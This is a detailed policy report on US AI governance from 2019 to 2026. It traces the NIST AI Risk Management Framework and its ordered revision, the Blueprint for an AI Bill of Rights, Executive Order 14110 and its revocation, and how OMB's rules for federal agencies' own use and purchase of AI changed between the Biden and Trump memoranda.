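Congress required NIST to keep the framework up to date but left much of the wording to the agency. Because NIST is part of the executive branch, an administration can have that wording changed without asking Congress. The administration has less freedom over bias, because even if NIST shortened its discussion of the subject, it would still have a statutory duty to support standards for bias testing.

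### The instruction to revise it

On July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework. The instruction appeared in America's AI Action Plan, the administration's list of AI policies, under a heading about protecting free speech and American values.

| Subject to remove | What version 1.0 contains |
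|---|---|
| Misinformation | The word does not appear |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks; diverse teams should inform decisions; DEI experts are among the people who help design AI |
| Climate change | The term does not appear, but organisations should assess the environmental impact of training and running models, and the appendix on AI-specific risks mentions the effect of computing on the planet |

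The framework therefore does not mention two of the three subjects by name. The White House may also have meant companion documents, such as the profile on generative AI that NIST published in July 2024. A narrow reading of the instruction would remove a few passages about who should sit on a team. A broader reading could also remove the environmental assessment and change the definition of fairness, which mentions equity.

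A supporter of the change could argue that a company's hiring is a matter for employment law and that a technical guide works without the passages on teams. When NIST included them in 2023, it gave the practical reason that people with different backgrounds make hidden assumptions explicit and notice problems that others miss. That reason would still apply to a text that asked for varied expertise and experience but left out demographics, though a team chosen that way might know less about the people a system affects.

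The procedure is also open to objection, because NIST had promised to update the framework through an open, consensus-based process and the White House chose the deletions in advance. But NIST can still consult the public on the revised text, and elected governments commonly give agencies instructions.

More than a year later, NIST had still not published a revision. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, repeated the instruction in August 2026 and said that "a revised version is in progress". The old text remained below it, including its references to equitable outcomes and the planet. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a vendor's guide whose sources the company last reviewed on October 17, was still based on version 1.0. When the revision appears, it should be easy to compare with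 the old text, because NIST has undertaken to number each version and list every change. NIST had also planned a formal review by 2028, with outside input.

NIST continued its other work on the same subjects. In April 2026 it announced a profile on trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The Action Plan, which had ordered the deletions, also led NIST to hold a workshop in May on handling AI incidents, including attacks and malfunctions. More than 400 people attended. On transparency, NIST issued draft templates in July for the documentation that AI developers publish about their systems, and invited comments until September.

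Its November report on the workshop calls these "SI incidents". On September 29, Trump had signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name* that this left the legal definitions unchanged for the time being. Trump called superintelligence "a much more accurate term", but AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". NIST used both terms. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited the day after the order, has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". The revision of the framework itself had already taken 14 months by then.

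### Who uses the framework, and to what effect

Many people refer to the framework, but it is harder to show that they follow it. In May 2026 a national contact point added it to the OECD's database of AI policies. The entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes it as a voluntary way to promote trustworthy and responsible AI. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) defined the framework as NIST's 2023 document "or any successor document". Under such a clause, a revision by the executive branch would automatically change what the law refers to.

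Consultants sell advice based on the framework. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) told companies not to wait for the revision because the core structure was stable. The vendor's guide for financial firms uses the seven characteristics to organise what bank, insurance and securities supervisors expect, though it concedes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. Businesses that sell such advice have an interest in describing the framework as important. NIST publishes examples of organisations that use it, but these don't show how common its use is or what would have happened without it.

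Even an accurate count of users would be hard to interpret. One company might complete all 72 subcategories and cancel a product because of the results, while another might copy the seven characteristics into a policy that no engineer reads. Both could truthfully say they use the framework, because NIST allows organisations to choose the parts that suit them. This flexibility makes the framework usable by small firms as well as banks, and it probably helped the framework survive a change of government.

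There is little evidence that the framework changes practice. Shah's testimony is one executive's account of his own company, and he did not say what it had done differently as a result. NIST wrote in 2023 that it would later develop ways to evaluate the framework, including how to measure whether AI systems had become more trustworthy, and encouraged users to assess their own progress in the meantime. A convincing study would compare similar organisations with and without the framework, and count the systems they changed or abandoned and the harms that followed. NIST also wrote that managing risk well takes accountability, suitable incentives and commitment from senior managers, and that using the framework "alone will not lead to these changes".

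## Executive Order 14110 and what its revocation changed

Congress told NIST to write its framework, but Joe Biden's administration produced two sets of AI principles on its own initiative. The first, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, came out in October 2022 and was not binding. The second was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which was revoked less than 15 months later. While in force, it bound federal agencies and placed one significant duty on companies.

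### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, wrote the Blueprint. Its director, Eric Lander, and his deputy, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, had called for a bill of rights for the age of AI in a magazine article in October 2021. The office spent the next year gathering views from companies, researchers, campaigners and the public. It settled on five principles:

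1. Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before people depend on it and monitor it afterwards.
2. Protection from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified different treatment or effects, caused by an automated system, on people in a legally protected group.
3. Data privacy: people should have a say in how others use data about them.
4. Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a result that affects them.
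5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: where appropriate, people should be able to opt out in favour of a human, and to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

OSTP stated at the front of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that it was non-binding and did not constitute government policy. If an American city had run a welfare model like Amsterdam's, an applicant could have cited the Blueprint to ask for a notice, a reason and a review by a caseworker, but she could not have sued if the city refused. The title was therefore a little misleading, since courts do enforce the Bill of Rights in the US Constitution. Because the Blueprint was not binding policy, Donald Trump had nothing to revoke, and it is not among the 78 documents he cancelled on January 20, 2025.

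### What Biden ordered in October 2023

ChatGPT appeared about two months after the Blueprint, and by August 2023 the White House was hurrying to prepare an order on AI. In the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, Biden argued that AI could make the country more prosperous and secure, but that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers and threaten national security. He told agencies to follow eight principles:

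1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The country should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI should support American workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. The government must protect consumers.
6. It must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. It should manage the risks of its own use of AI and hire people who understand the technology.
8. The United States should lead internationally, including on safeguards.

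The order's fourth principle covers fairness, and in it Biden promised to hold developers and users of AI to standards against "unlawful discrimination and abuse". The first principle includes robustness and calls for testing before and after deployment. No principle is devoted to transparency, although in the first Biden also promised labels that let people recognise AI-generated content. The order defines 33 terms, from "agency" to "watermarking", but not fairness, transparency, robustness or "trustworthy", the word in its title. Agencies had to work out what these terms meant in their own fields.

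*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides the order into 150 requirements. More than 50 federal bodies had the main responsibility for at least one. Hiring AI specialists for the government accounted for 21 requirements, more than any other topic. About 72% of all requirements had a deadline, nearly always within a year. The paper suggests that the White House may have been in a hurry because a new president could revoke the order.

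The order set deadlines for 90% of the requirements in its section on safety, compared with 64% in its section on civil rights. This probably made its fairness provisions somewhat easier to put off than its safety provisions, because the same group had found that agencies verifiably carried out tasks in earlier AI orders much more often when those tasks had deadlines.

### The duty to report large training runs

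Most of the order consisted of instructions to officials. The main exception directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety, for example by helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Since nobody can be sure what a model will do before training it, the order used computing power as a provisional test. It covered:

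- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- computing clusters in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections

A cluster at this threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or nearly 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, which real clusters do not reach. Developers had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected the weights from theft, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do harm. Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

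A president needs a statute to demand information from private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained how the law applied to AI. The bureau argued that because makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, the government had to know which companies were building advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military products. It said the government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

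Some Republicans in Congress considered this a misuse of the act. The bureau's argument is strongest on supply and reliability, which any buyer of military equipment would want to know about. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a chatbot helps terrorists, which are harder to justify as part of an industry study, although the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. Trump revoked the order before a court had decided the question.

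The bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent. Every quarter, companies above the thresholds would email the bureau their plans for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau would keep the answers confidential, so only the government would have learned more about frontier models.

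### How much of the order agencies carried out

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) explains how researchers checked the White House's claims about its own progress against public evidence. They marked a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient evidence of full implementation beyond the White House's fact sheet, such as an official announcement or independent reporting. They marked it as in progress if an agency had done part of the work or the work was ongoing, and as not verifiably implemented if they found no conclusive evidence.

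Ninety days after Executive Order 14110 was issued, the White House said agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then. Stanford HAI researchers confirmed 11, found eight in progress and could not verify the other two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of the 69 due requirements that the White House said were complete.

The 52% and 71% figures are not shares of all 150 requirements, and they count only what outsiders could verify, which is less than what agencies did. The Department of Homeland Security had good reason not to publish its assessments of how AI might expose power grids and other infrastructure to attack. The Transportation Department was said to have set up a working group, but the fact sheet was the only public trace of it, which is harder to justify. The researchers still considered the reporting clearly better than it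 had been under earlier AI orders, including those from Trump's first term.

When researchers last updated the findings in Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, in June 2024, they still listed company reporting as "in progress" because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to report. The White House announced in July that agencies had done everything due so far, and at the end of the year that they had met the order's goals apart from a few 2025 deadlines. The tracker cannot be used to confirm these later claims.

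This kind of count also gives a published report the same weight as a rule that changes how companies behave. It shows that agencies did a lot of work, mostly on time, but it doesn't measure whether AI became fairer or more robust as a result.

### The reversal, from January to July 2025

The revocation was expected. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, reported in July 2024 that the Republican Party's platform called for revoking the order. It also cited polling in which three quarters of voters in each party preferred a careful, slow approach to AI over being first.

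Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. In the new order's opening section, he criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. The same day, he froze new regulations until his officials had reviewed them.

Trump gave his reasons for the change in AI policy on January 23, when he signed Executive Order 14179. The White House's fact sheet for that day lists the revocation of Biden's order among the new order's effects, but the new order refers to Biden's as already revoked. The new order added a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump assigned the review to his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. They were to look for actions that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's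 "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025).

The test was so broad that almost any guidance on AI could pass or fail it, depending on who applied it. The order named only two documents that had to change, both OMB memoranda. It did not require the three advisers to publish a list of their findings, so outsiders have had to work out what happened to the rest agency by agency.

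Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The law firm Paul Hastings counted more than 90 policy actions in it. Like Biden's order, the plan assigns most of the work to agencies. Researchers at Georgetown University have made a tracker for it too, CSET (2025), which lists who is responsible for each provision, who supports them and what kind of action they should take.

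The plan has far more in common with Biden's order on robustness than on fairness. It calls for research on making AI systems robust and on understanding how they work, for government tests of whether frontier models threaten national security, and for safeguards against people ordering dangerous genetic material. Biden had asked for versions of all these. The plan drops his commitment to equity and calls instead for AI that protects free speech and is free from ideological bias.

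### The administration's reasons and the replies

In its fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House argued that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", and that burdensome requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. It also wanted AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration presented the change as a return to the policy of Trump's first term, when he signed the first executive order on AI in 2019 and committed to doubling research funding.

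Many in industry agreed. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had criticised Biden's order when it appeared. Senator Ted Cruz had called its measures "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who argued that most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster". The newspaper noted that a Chinese firm had just announced new gains.

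Critics of the revocation could point out that the order had demanded little of companies. It did not require a licence to train or release a model, and it banned no uses. Few developers trained models large enough to fall under the reporting duty, and the proposed rule would have had them send an email every three months and answer follow-up questions. Trump also revoked the order's long section on promoting innovation, which had made visas easier for AI specialists to obtain and given researchers access to computing power.

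The Trump administration had a stronger case against the regulation the order could lead to than against its existing requirements. Companies had little to comply with in January 2025, but they had reason to fear heavier regulation later. Biden had told the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's voluntary framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and had told officials to then "take steps" to make appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory. The Commerce Department could also change the reporting thresholds whenever it saw fit.

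In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepted that the new government would change priorities, but warned that losing its main body for testing frontier models would harm both American industry and the public. This argument appeals to the administration's own aim of helping industry, since companies may find customers more easily if someone credible has tested their products. The legal publication Lawfare was more concerned about safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias, which it expected any new order to omit.

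The dispute is hard to settle with evidence because the order was in force so briefly. The administration's fact sheet names no company that had delayed or abandoned a product because of the order. Defenders of the reporting duty also lack evidence, since the reports were secret and outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned anything from them that prevented harm.

### What happened to the order's products

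By the time Trump revoked the order, agencies had published or created more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and councils under it. The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) therefore called the revocation "to some degree a symbolic first move". The table sorts the most important products by what happened to them.

| Product | What happened | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large training runs | Ended at once | The duty depended on the order; the regulation was never final |
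| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers who train large models | Never began | The regulation was only a proposal |
| Homeland Security's AI safety board | Lost its members in January 2025 | The department can dismiss its advisers |
| Guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | Withdrawn in September 2025 | An agency can cancel its own guidance without public comment |
| OMB's two memoranda on federal AI | Replaced in April 2025 | OMB can rewrite its instructions, but a statute requires it to issue some |
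| Screening rules for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 | They were White House policy, tied to research funding |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Continued | The National Science Foundation has its own powers and budget |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name | The Commerce Department had set it up under its own powers |
| NIST's profile on generative AI | Remained available | It was a finished publication, and NIST has its own mandate |
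| Changes to the H-1B visa for skilled workers | Remained in force | They were in a final regulation based on immigration law |

Company reporting was the most important loss. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted this reporting. Biden's officials had proposed a rule meant to protect it but ran out of time to finish it. Public comments were due by October 11, 2024, which left 101 days to answer them and publish a final version before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still lists the rule as proposed.

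A final rule would have been harder to remove. The draft cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order that delegates powers under the act to the Commerce Department, and Biden's AI order. The first two would have survived the revocation, so the department would probably have needed a new rulemaking to repeal the duty. It could have stopped enforcing the duty in the meantime. The government could still send companies another survey as long as Congress kept renewing the act, but it was no longer under instruction to do so.

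A future rule on cloud computing would not need Biden's order as its basis either. Biden wanted American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. That proposal rested on emergency economic powers and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. In a letter of March 17, 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump told Congress that the emergency was still in effect. He had also ordered work on identity checks for foreign cloud customers on the last full day of his first term.

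Guidance lasted longer than reporting requirements because an agency had to decide to withdraw it. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that finished reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The housing department took eight months to withdraw two documents from 2024, which explained how the Fair Housing Act applies when landlords screen tenants with software and when platforms choose who sees a housing advertisement. The act did not change and tenants can still sue under it, but they lost guidance they could cite, and landlords and software companies lost the department's account of what it expected of them.

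The advisory board at Homeland Security ended much sooner. Biden had ordered the department to create it under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary set up advisory committees. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in the first days of the new administration, so the board's end had little to do with the revocation of the AI order.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to give agencies instructions on AI, so OMB had less freedom than the housing department. It could change the two memoranda but could not leave agencies without instructions. No statute required the DNA screening rules, under which federally funded researchers had to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that checked orders for dangerous sequences. The White House therefore had more freedom over these rules, but Trump asked for a revised or new version because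 he shared the concern behind them.

The revocation removed the instruction that created the research resource pilot, but the National Science Foundation remained its funding agency. The pilot gives academics access to computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford, with contributions from 10 other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. ARI expected the foundation to continue existing projects until the pilot's planned end in January 2026, perhaps without accepting new ones. The July 2025 Action Plan called for a lasting organisation to run the resource.

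A final rule would have protected the company reporting requirement from the revocation, as it protected the changes to the H-1B visa. In his AI order, Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to continue an H-1B rulemaking it had already begun. The department published the final rule in December 2024, and it took effect on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. The revocation did not affect the rule because its authority came from immigration law and the department had completed the rulemaking procedure.

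## Rules for US agencies' own use of AI, 2019–2026

In January 2025, Trump ordered two OMB memoranda rewritten. They belong to a set of rules that began before Biden's order. Since 2019, three administrations have told federal agencies how to use AI in their own work. Agencies now use it to help doctors review breast exams, check travellers' identities and look for fraud in loan programmes. Each administration built on the previous one's text, so the rules can be compared clause by clause.

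### Two orders and two statutes

Executive Order 13859, which Trump signed in February 2019, was mainly about American leadership in AI research and industry. It also required OMB to advise agencies on how to regulate AI outside the government. OMB did so in November 2020 in memorandum M-21-06, which covers regulation, alternatives to regulation and ways to reduce barriers to AI. Agencies then had to publish plans for following it.

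Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, dealt with the government's own AI. It stated nine principles, under which agencies' use of AI should be:

1. lawful and respectful of the nation's values
2. purposeful and performance-driven
3. accurate, reliable and effective
4. safe, secure and resilient
5. understandable
6. responsible and traceable
7. regularly monitored
8. transparent
9. accountable

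The principles do not include fairness, although the first covers compliance with civil-rights law. The order also created the use-case inventory, which requires each agency to compile a public list of its AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's archived page *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) explains that the duty covers uses that are neither classified nor sensitive, "to the extent practicable". Biden left the order in force, and OMB still cites it.

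Congress gave these rules a basis in law. The AI in Government Act, also from December 2020, required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, the memorandum had to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI and identify best practices for addressing discriminatory impact on legally protected groups. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 wrote the inventory into law, so a president can no longer abolish it without Congress.

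For several years agencies did little that outsiders could confirm. For a study Stanford HAI published in December 2022, researchers checked each requirement in the two orders and the 2020 act and searched for evidence from more than 200 agencies. They called the findings "sobering" and the implementation weak and inconsistent. Only 12% of the agencies covered by Order 13859 had published the required plans, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025). Agencies may have done more than they published.

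A year later, GAO found most inventories incomplete or inaccurate and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that OMB issue the guidance federal law required. OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024, more than three years after Congress had asked for it.

### Biden's memorandum and Trump's replacement

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, applied the principles by setting minimum practices for agencies' riskiest uses of AI. OMB justified these by arguing that AI could improve public services, but that relying on it for official decisions could make those decisions unsafe, unfair or unlawful. An agency that had not adopted the practices for a system by December 1, 2024 had to stop using that system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

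This memorandum stayed in force when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, as Just Security noted at the time. On April 3, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. In the White House's announcement (2025), Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the new policies would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and save money. Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI.

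| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, with extra duties for the second | High-impact AI, with the same duties for every use |
| Testing | In conditions close to real use; no deployment unless the results show benefits and controlled risks | Before deployment, with a plan for reducing risks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk |
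| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not make without additional oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Notice to affected people | When they use a service that relies on AI, and when AI leads to a decision against them | Only in pilots, when possible |
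| Opt-out | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable, but not for fraud detection or criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Discrimination checks | Test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups | Describe data on protected groups; plan for and monitor possible unlawful discrimination |
| Waivers | The Chief AI Officer may grant them, and reports them to OMB and the public | The same |
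| Deadline | December 1, 2024; OMB could extend it by up to a year | April 3, 2026; pilots are exempt |

OMB kept the roles and committees that Biden had introduced. Every agency still needs a Chief AI Officer, and the largest still need a governance board led by the deputy secretary. Agencies can still waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

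The new memorandum added some safeguards. The chance to appeal now covers AI that affects safety as well as rights, and a named official has to accept the risk of each high-impact use in writing. OMB also exempted pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices. Biden's OMB had encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing but had not exempted them.

### What OMB cut

Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. M-25-21 does not include this requirement. OMB kept the chance to appeal, but the omission weakens it, because people who don't know that AI contributed to a decision have little reason to ask someone to check what it did. They may still find out through the ordinary appeals process, or if another law entitles them to an explanation.

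OMB also dropped the duty to consult affected communities, and now asks agencies to let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate. It removed the opt-out too, which was already weak because agencies had to offer it only where practicable and could refuse if it would cause them undue hardship.

The cut to discrimination checks matters most for fairness. Under Biden, OMB's memo M-24-10 required agencies to compare groups on measures such as accuracy, precision and reliability. It did not specify which measure of fairness to use, though different measures can favour different groups, as with Amsterdam's welfare model. Agencies also had to check whether a model was using other facts as proxies for a protected characteristic, and to reduce disparities that decreased equity even if they were lawful.

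Under M-25-21, agencies describe what their data contain about protected groups and watch for violations of civil-rights law. OMB no longer tells them to compare results between groups, though they still can and may need to in order to detect discrimination. These brief instructions probably fall short of the best practices on discriminatory impact that Congress asked OMB to identify. However, a court may never decide the question, because OMB presents its new text as consistent with the act and says that the text creates no rights for the public.

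OMB also shortened the list of uses it presumes to be risky. It removed election infrastructure, emotion detection, the imitation of a person's voice or likeness without consent, cheating detection in education, and recommendations about child custody. Some of these uses may still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, but agencies now have to determine that themselves.

A less visible change narrowed which AI uses are presumed risky. Both memoranda define risky AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a significant decision. Biden's OMB presumed that a listed use was risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. An agency could overcome the presumption only if its Chief AI Officer documented a risk assessment and reported the decision to OMB within 30 days. Trump's OMB applies the presumption only if the AI's output already serves as a principal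 basis, although the presumption was supposed to help establish whether it does. Any appropriate official can now exempt a listed use by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision if it asks.

### Whether continuity outweighs change

*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a comparison by the think tank Brookings, concludes that OMB reinforced Biden's system instead of dismantling it. A count of the minimum practices partly supports this. M-24-10 had nine practices for all risky AI, and OMB kept eight of them in some form, dropping only the duty to give public notice. M-24-10 also had six practices for rights-impacting AI. OMB kept appeals, weakened public consultation and monitoring for discrimination, and removed the comparison between groups, the notice of adverse decisions and the general opt-out.

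Brookings's conclusion is therefore right about how agencies manage AI internally, but it fits less well for the people whose cases agencies use AI to decide. A benefits office must still test its software, train its staff and have someone outside the project review the assessment, but it owes the applicant less than before. Brookings mentions the shorter list of risky uses but not the loss of notice, opt-out and group comparisons. It also describes the public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 already required it.

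Supporters of the change could reply that the dropped clauses had many exceptions and partly repeated duties under other laws. OMB wrote that it wanted to reduce "redundancy and unnecessary burden" and that precautions should be proportionate to risk. This argument is stronger for dropping the opt-out than for dropping notice, because giving notice takes little extra work when an agency is already writing to someone about a decision.

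### Rules for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so OMB has a companion memorandum on procurement. In April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced Biden's 2024 version, M-24-18, with M-25-22. Brookings found the continuity between the two more striking than the change. Both encourage competition, cooperation between agencies and attention to risk, and both warn against dependence on a single vendor.

Under M-25-22, a vendor that wants to use an agency's non-public data to train its commercial models must first get the agency's explicit permission. Biden's OMB had already recommended contract terms with the same restriction in M-24-10. M-25-22 also urges agencies to buy American AI, and it gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, 200 days to build an online collection of contract language and purchasing advice.

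Agencies had until December 29, 2025 to bring their policies into compliance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from past purchases. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that the Defense Department, DHS, Veterans Affairs and GSA itself were not prepared to share such lessons because their policies did not require them to collect lessons systematically.

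Vendors have to comply with these requirements only once they are in a contract or a procurement rule. GSA issued a standard AI clause around the end of September 2026, as a deviation from the existing procurement regulation. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that some people who had commented on the plan were relieved but still worried about how it would work. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also required agencies to write terms on ideological neutrality into contracts for language models.

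### Chief AI Officers and compliance plans

Agencies complied more visibly with M-24-10 than with the earlier orders. Stanford HAI found that by October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The 12% for Order 13859 is not strictly comparable, because it covers a different set of agencies and a different kind of plan, but the increase is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

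The same study found named Chief AI Officers at 94% of these large agencies, but at only 30% of all 266 agencies it examined. Of the officers it could identify, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. Most agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's work, excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million for its digital and AI office.

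Agencies had to publish new plans by September 30, 2025, and FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20. It found neither a plan nor the newly required AI strategy for nine of the 24 largest agencies, although all 24 had published plans within weeks of the deadline a year earlier. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when FedScoop asked. The government's AI website had also stopped listing the Chief AI Officers.

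### What the inventories count

The inventories have grown quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The 2025 government-wide inventory lists 3,611 uses.

Sources disagree about the size of this increase. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105%, based on 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. The lower 2024 count probably omits agencies that reported late. The Transportation and Education departments, for example, were missing from the first consolidated list.

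Part of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to include research projects in its count (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total would have risen by about 50%.

The inventories also leave out many uses of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use some common commercial products without listing each use, unless it is high-impact. According to Brookings, the 2025 figures also exclude AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team.

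Agencies reported 351 safety- or rights-impacting uses in 2024 and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, but their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Veterans Affairs alone accounted for 215 of the 445. NASA lowered the share by adding hundreds of research projects and hardly any high-impact uses, so the drop does not prove that agencies applied a laxer standard. Brookings therefore matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, while another eight uses gained it. The uses that lost the label included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

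Waivers have been rare, and none of the compliance plans that FedScoop read in 2025 reported an approved one. OMB did grant one-year extensions for 206 uses under M-24-10, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024), a summary by the AI-auditing company BABL AI. Agencies could avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a use they had presumed to be high-impact was not, as they did for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. This requires only a written explanation to the Chief AI Officer, while a waiver requires a risk assessment by the officer and a report to OMB within 30 days.

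### The deadline of April 3, 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. The new deadline was 16 months later than Biden's for systems without an extension. FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Veterans Affairs, which had by far the most work to do, filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information in its inventory about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

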